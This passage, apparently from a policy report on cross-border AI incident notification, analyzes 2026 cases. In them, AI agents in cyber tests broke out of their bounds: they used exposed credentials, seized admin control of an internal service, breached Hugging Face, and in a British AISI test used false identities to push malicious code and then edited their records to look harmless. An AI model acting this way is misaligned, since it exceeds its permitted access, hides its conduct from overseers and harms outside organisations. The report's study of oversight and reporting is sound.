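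There had been earlier signs. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service, and some agents reached the internet without permission. On 26 May, agents used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site, although OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. An internal team saw some of this activity around the same time. A month later, a security alert led staff to the agents in a cyber test, and the people on call let the test continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. The responders took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

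A duty to notify as soon as the developer knows would have changed very little in July, since OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The American definition of a control incident, which appeared only in October, would probably have covered the events of late May, and a warning then would have given Hugging Face six weeks to prepare. But on 5 July the executives in charge of incident response did not understand what the agents' messages meant, and no rule could have made them report a danger they had not recognised.

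Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events from its own logs, but could not identify the attacker. It wondered whether the attack used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

Safeguards on leading commercial models also hindered the investigation. They blocked the investigators' requests to analyze the attack logs because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. An agreement on assistance could address this at step 2 by having developers arrange in advance how a verified victim gets access to a capable model.

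Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, since its chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The EU's AI Office later opened its investigation, and the diplomatic steps of the autumn followed. As far as is publicly known, no government ordered OpenAI to stop anything. OpenAI shut down the model itself, but it took nine days from finding the connection to shut down the last version.

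Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to explain what happened. Fortune (2026) reported that on 29 July Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier announcement and promised more in the coming weeks. OpenAI did bring in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

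The minimal agreement would barely have applied. Both companies are American, and official lists of critical infrastructure do not usually include sites for sharing AI models. The incident might have counted as a loss of control, because the agents found a new way out within days of the repairs, but OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. OpenAI also found that the agents had used a customer's account at a second company. Its report calls that company only "Organization 1", so outsiders cannot check whether this part of the incident crossed a border. The thicker agreement would have covered the break-in wherever the victim was. It would have required OpenAI to report the near misses it had recognised, and allowed a joint restriction if the company had refused to stop.

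Similar incidents at other developers soon became public. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September assessment, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

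OpenAI's agents defeated barriers, while Anthropic's models went through a connection that people had left open by mistake. The remedies differ, though the difference will matter little to a company whose network was broken into. In each case, the model was being tested on its hacking skill and could reach outsiders' systems. Gomez and colleagues treat similar behaviour in different models within 90 days as a cluster, so these cases would qualify if the break-ins were as close together as the disclosures.

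### The British test

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, agents in an AISI cybersecurity test began acting against real people and organisations. One of the models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking so that it could measure the models' maximum capabilities.

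The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In the most serious sequence, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. When somebody objected, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

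Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. A stunt seems unlikely in the British case, because a government body exposed its own mistakes and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms.

### Why 10 in 122 is not a failure rate

Agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. It would be wrong to conclude that a deployed AI product attacks strangers 8% of the time. AISI's customers, so to speak, had asked for hacking. The filters were off, nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that the task had no permitted solution. (Some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.)

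The average also depends on how often AISI happened to run each model. Nineteen unauthorized actions came from the ten runs, two of them from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other seventeen from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The counts by model therefore work out as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
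| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had run all seven models equally often and each model's share had stayed the same, the average would have been about 3%. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could make others more likely.

OpenAI has some evidence of how much the setting matters. After the Hugging Face break-in, it measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure around a cyber test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under the standard ChatGPT set-up and instructions. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, on a different task. Even a very low rate could matter in ordinary use. If people started several million runs a day, one bad run in a million would mean several bad runs a day. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, testers would need a sample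 of everyday tasks with the usual safeguards on.

### Whether to notify other countries of a near miss

AISI told GitHub before publishing, worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted, and got in touch with other affected parties. Its public account mentions no notice to a foreign government, and nothing required one. The minimal agreement would not have covered the event either, because an attack on a software project counts as an attack on critical infrastructure only if the infrastructure depends on that project.

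There is still a good case for notification. The models and GitHub are American, and users anywhere might have installed the malicious code. The operator was part of the British state, so Britain could hardly have denied responsibility for damage abroad. Early notice would have helped show good faith.

Foreign testers had the most to gain from an early warning, because any institute with access to the same models could have been running a similar test that week. AISI stopped its own test on 28 July and published its findings on 4 August. A short confidential notice on 28 July could have advised others to cut off internet access until they had checked their set-ups.

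The usual worries that reporting will produce too many notices or help attackers are weak objections here. One notice would have been enough for all nineteen actions, since most came from one agent's sustained effort, and it could have left out the methods. It should have separated what the agent did from guesses about why. Eurasia Review's opinion piece treats this distinction as essential and warns that an agent's fluent explanation of its own conduct cannot replace the logs. AISI still could not say when, or whether, the agent understood that its targets were real.

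A notice does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. OpenAI publicly announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked a real company during a cyber test, yet AISI started a test with open internet access within days. AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit its judgement about that risk. OpenAI's first announcement contained few technical lessons, so a fuller and more specific warning might have had more effect.

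A near miss of this kind justifies only notification and an exchange of lessons (steps 1 and 2). If it happened today, the early-warning promise that OpenAI and Anthropic made in the Paris Call would cover it. No such promise by Britain would apply. Britain ran the test but has not signed the Call.

| | Grok, winter 2025–26 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | AISI test, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Millions of sexualized images, an estimated 23,000 of them of children | Exposed credentials and data, copied private code | None found |
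| Who knew first | Users and victims, in public | Hugging Face knew of the break-in; OpenAI had missed signs since May | AISI, three days after the first action |
| Across borders? | Yes | Not clearly: both companies are American | Yes: British operator, American models and platform |
| Triggers met | OECD incident; eight criteria | OECD incident; US control incident; EU duty disputed | OECD hazard; US control incident |
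| Minimal agreement would permit | Notices and shared evidence about images of children | Little, unless it counts as loss of control | Nothing |
| Thicker agreement would permit | Joint restriction of image editing | Earlier warning, help for the victim, joint restriction if OpenAI refused to stop | Notice to other governments and testers |
| Actual response | Separate national measures; a joint warning that named no company | OpenAI stopped the model; report to law enforcement; EU investigation | AISI ended the test, told affected parties and published within a week |
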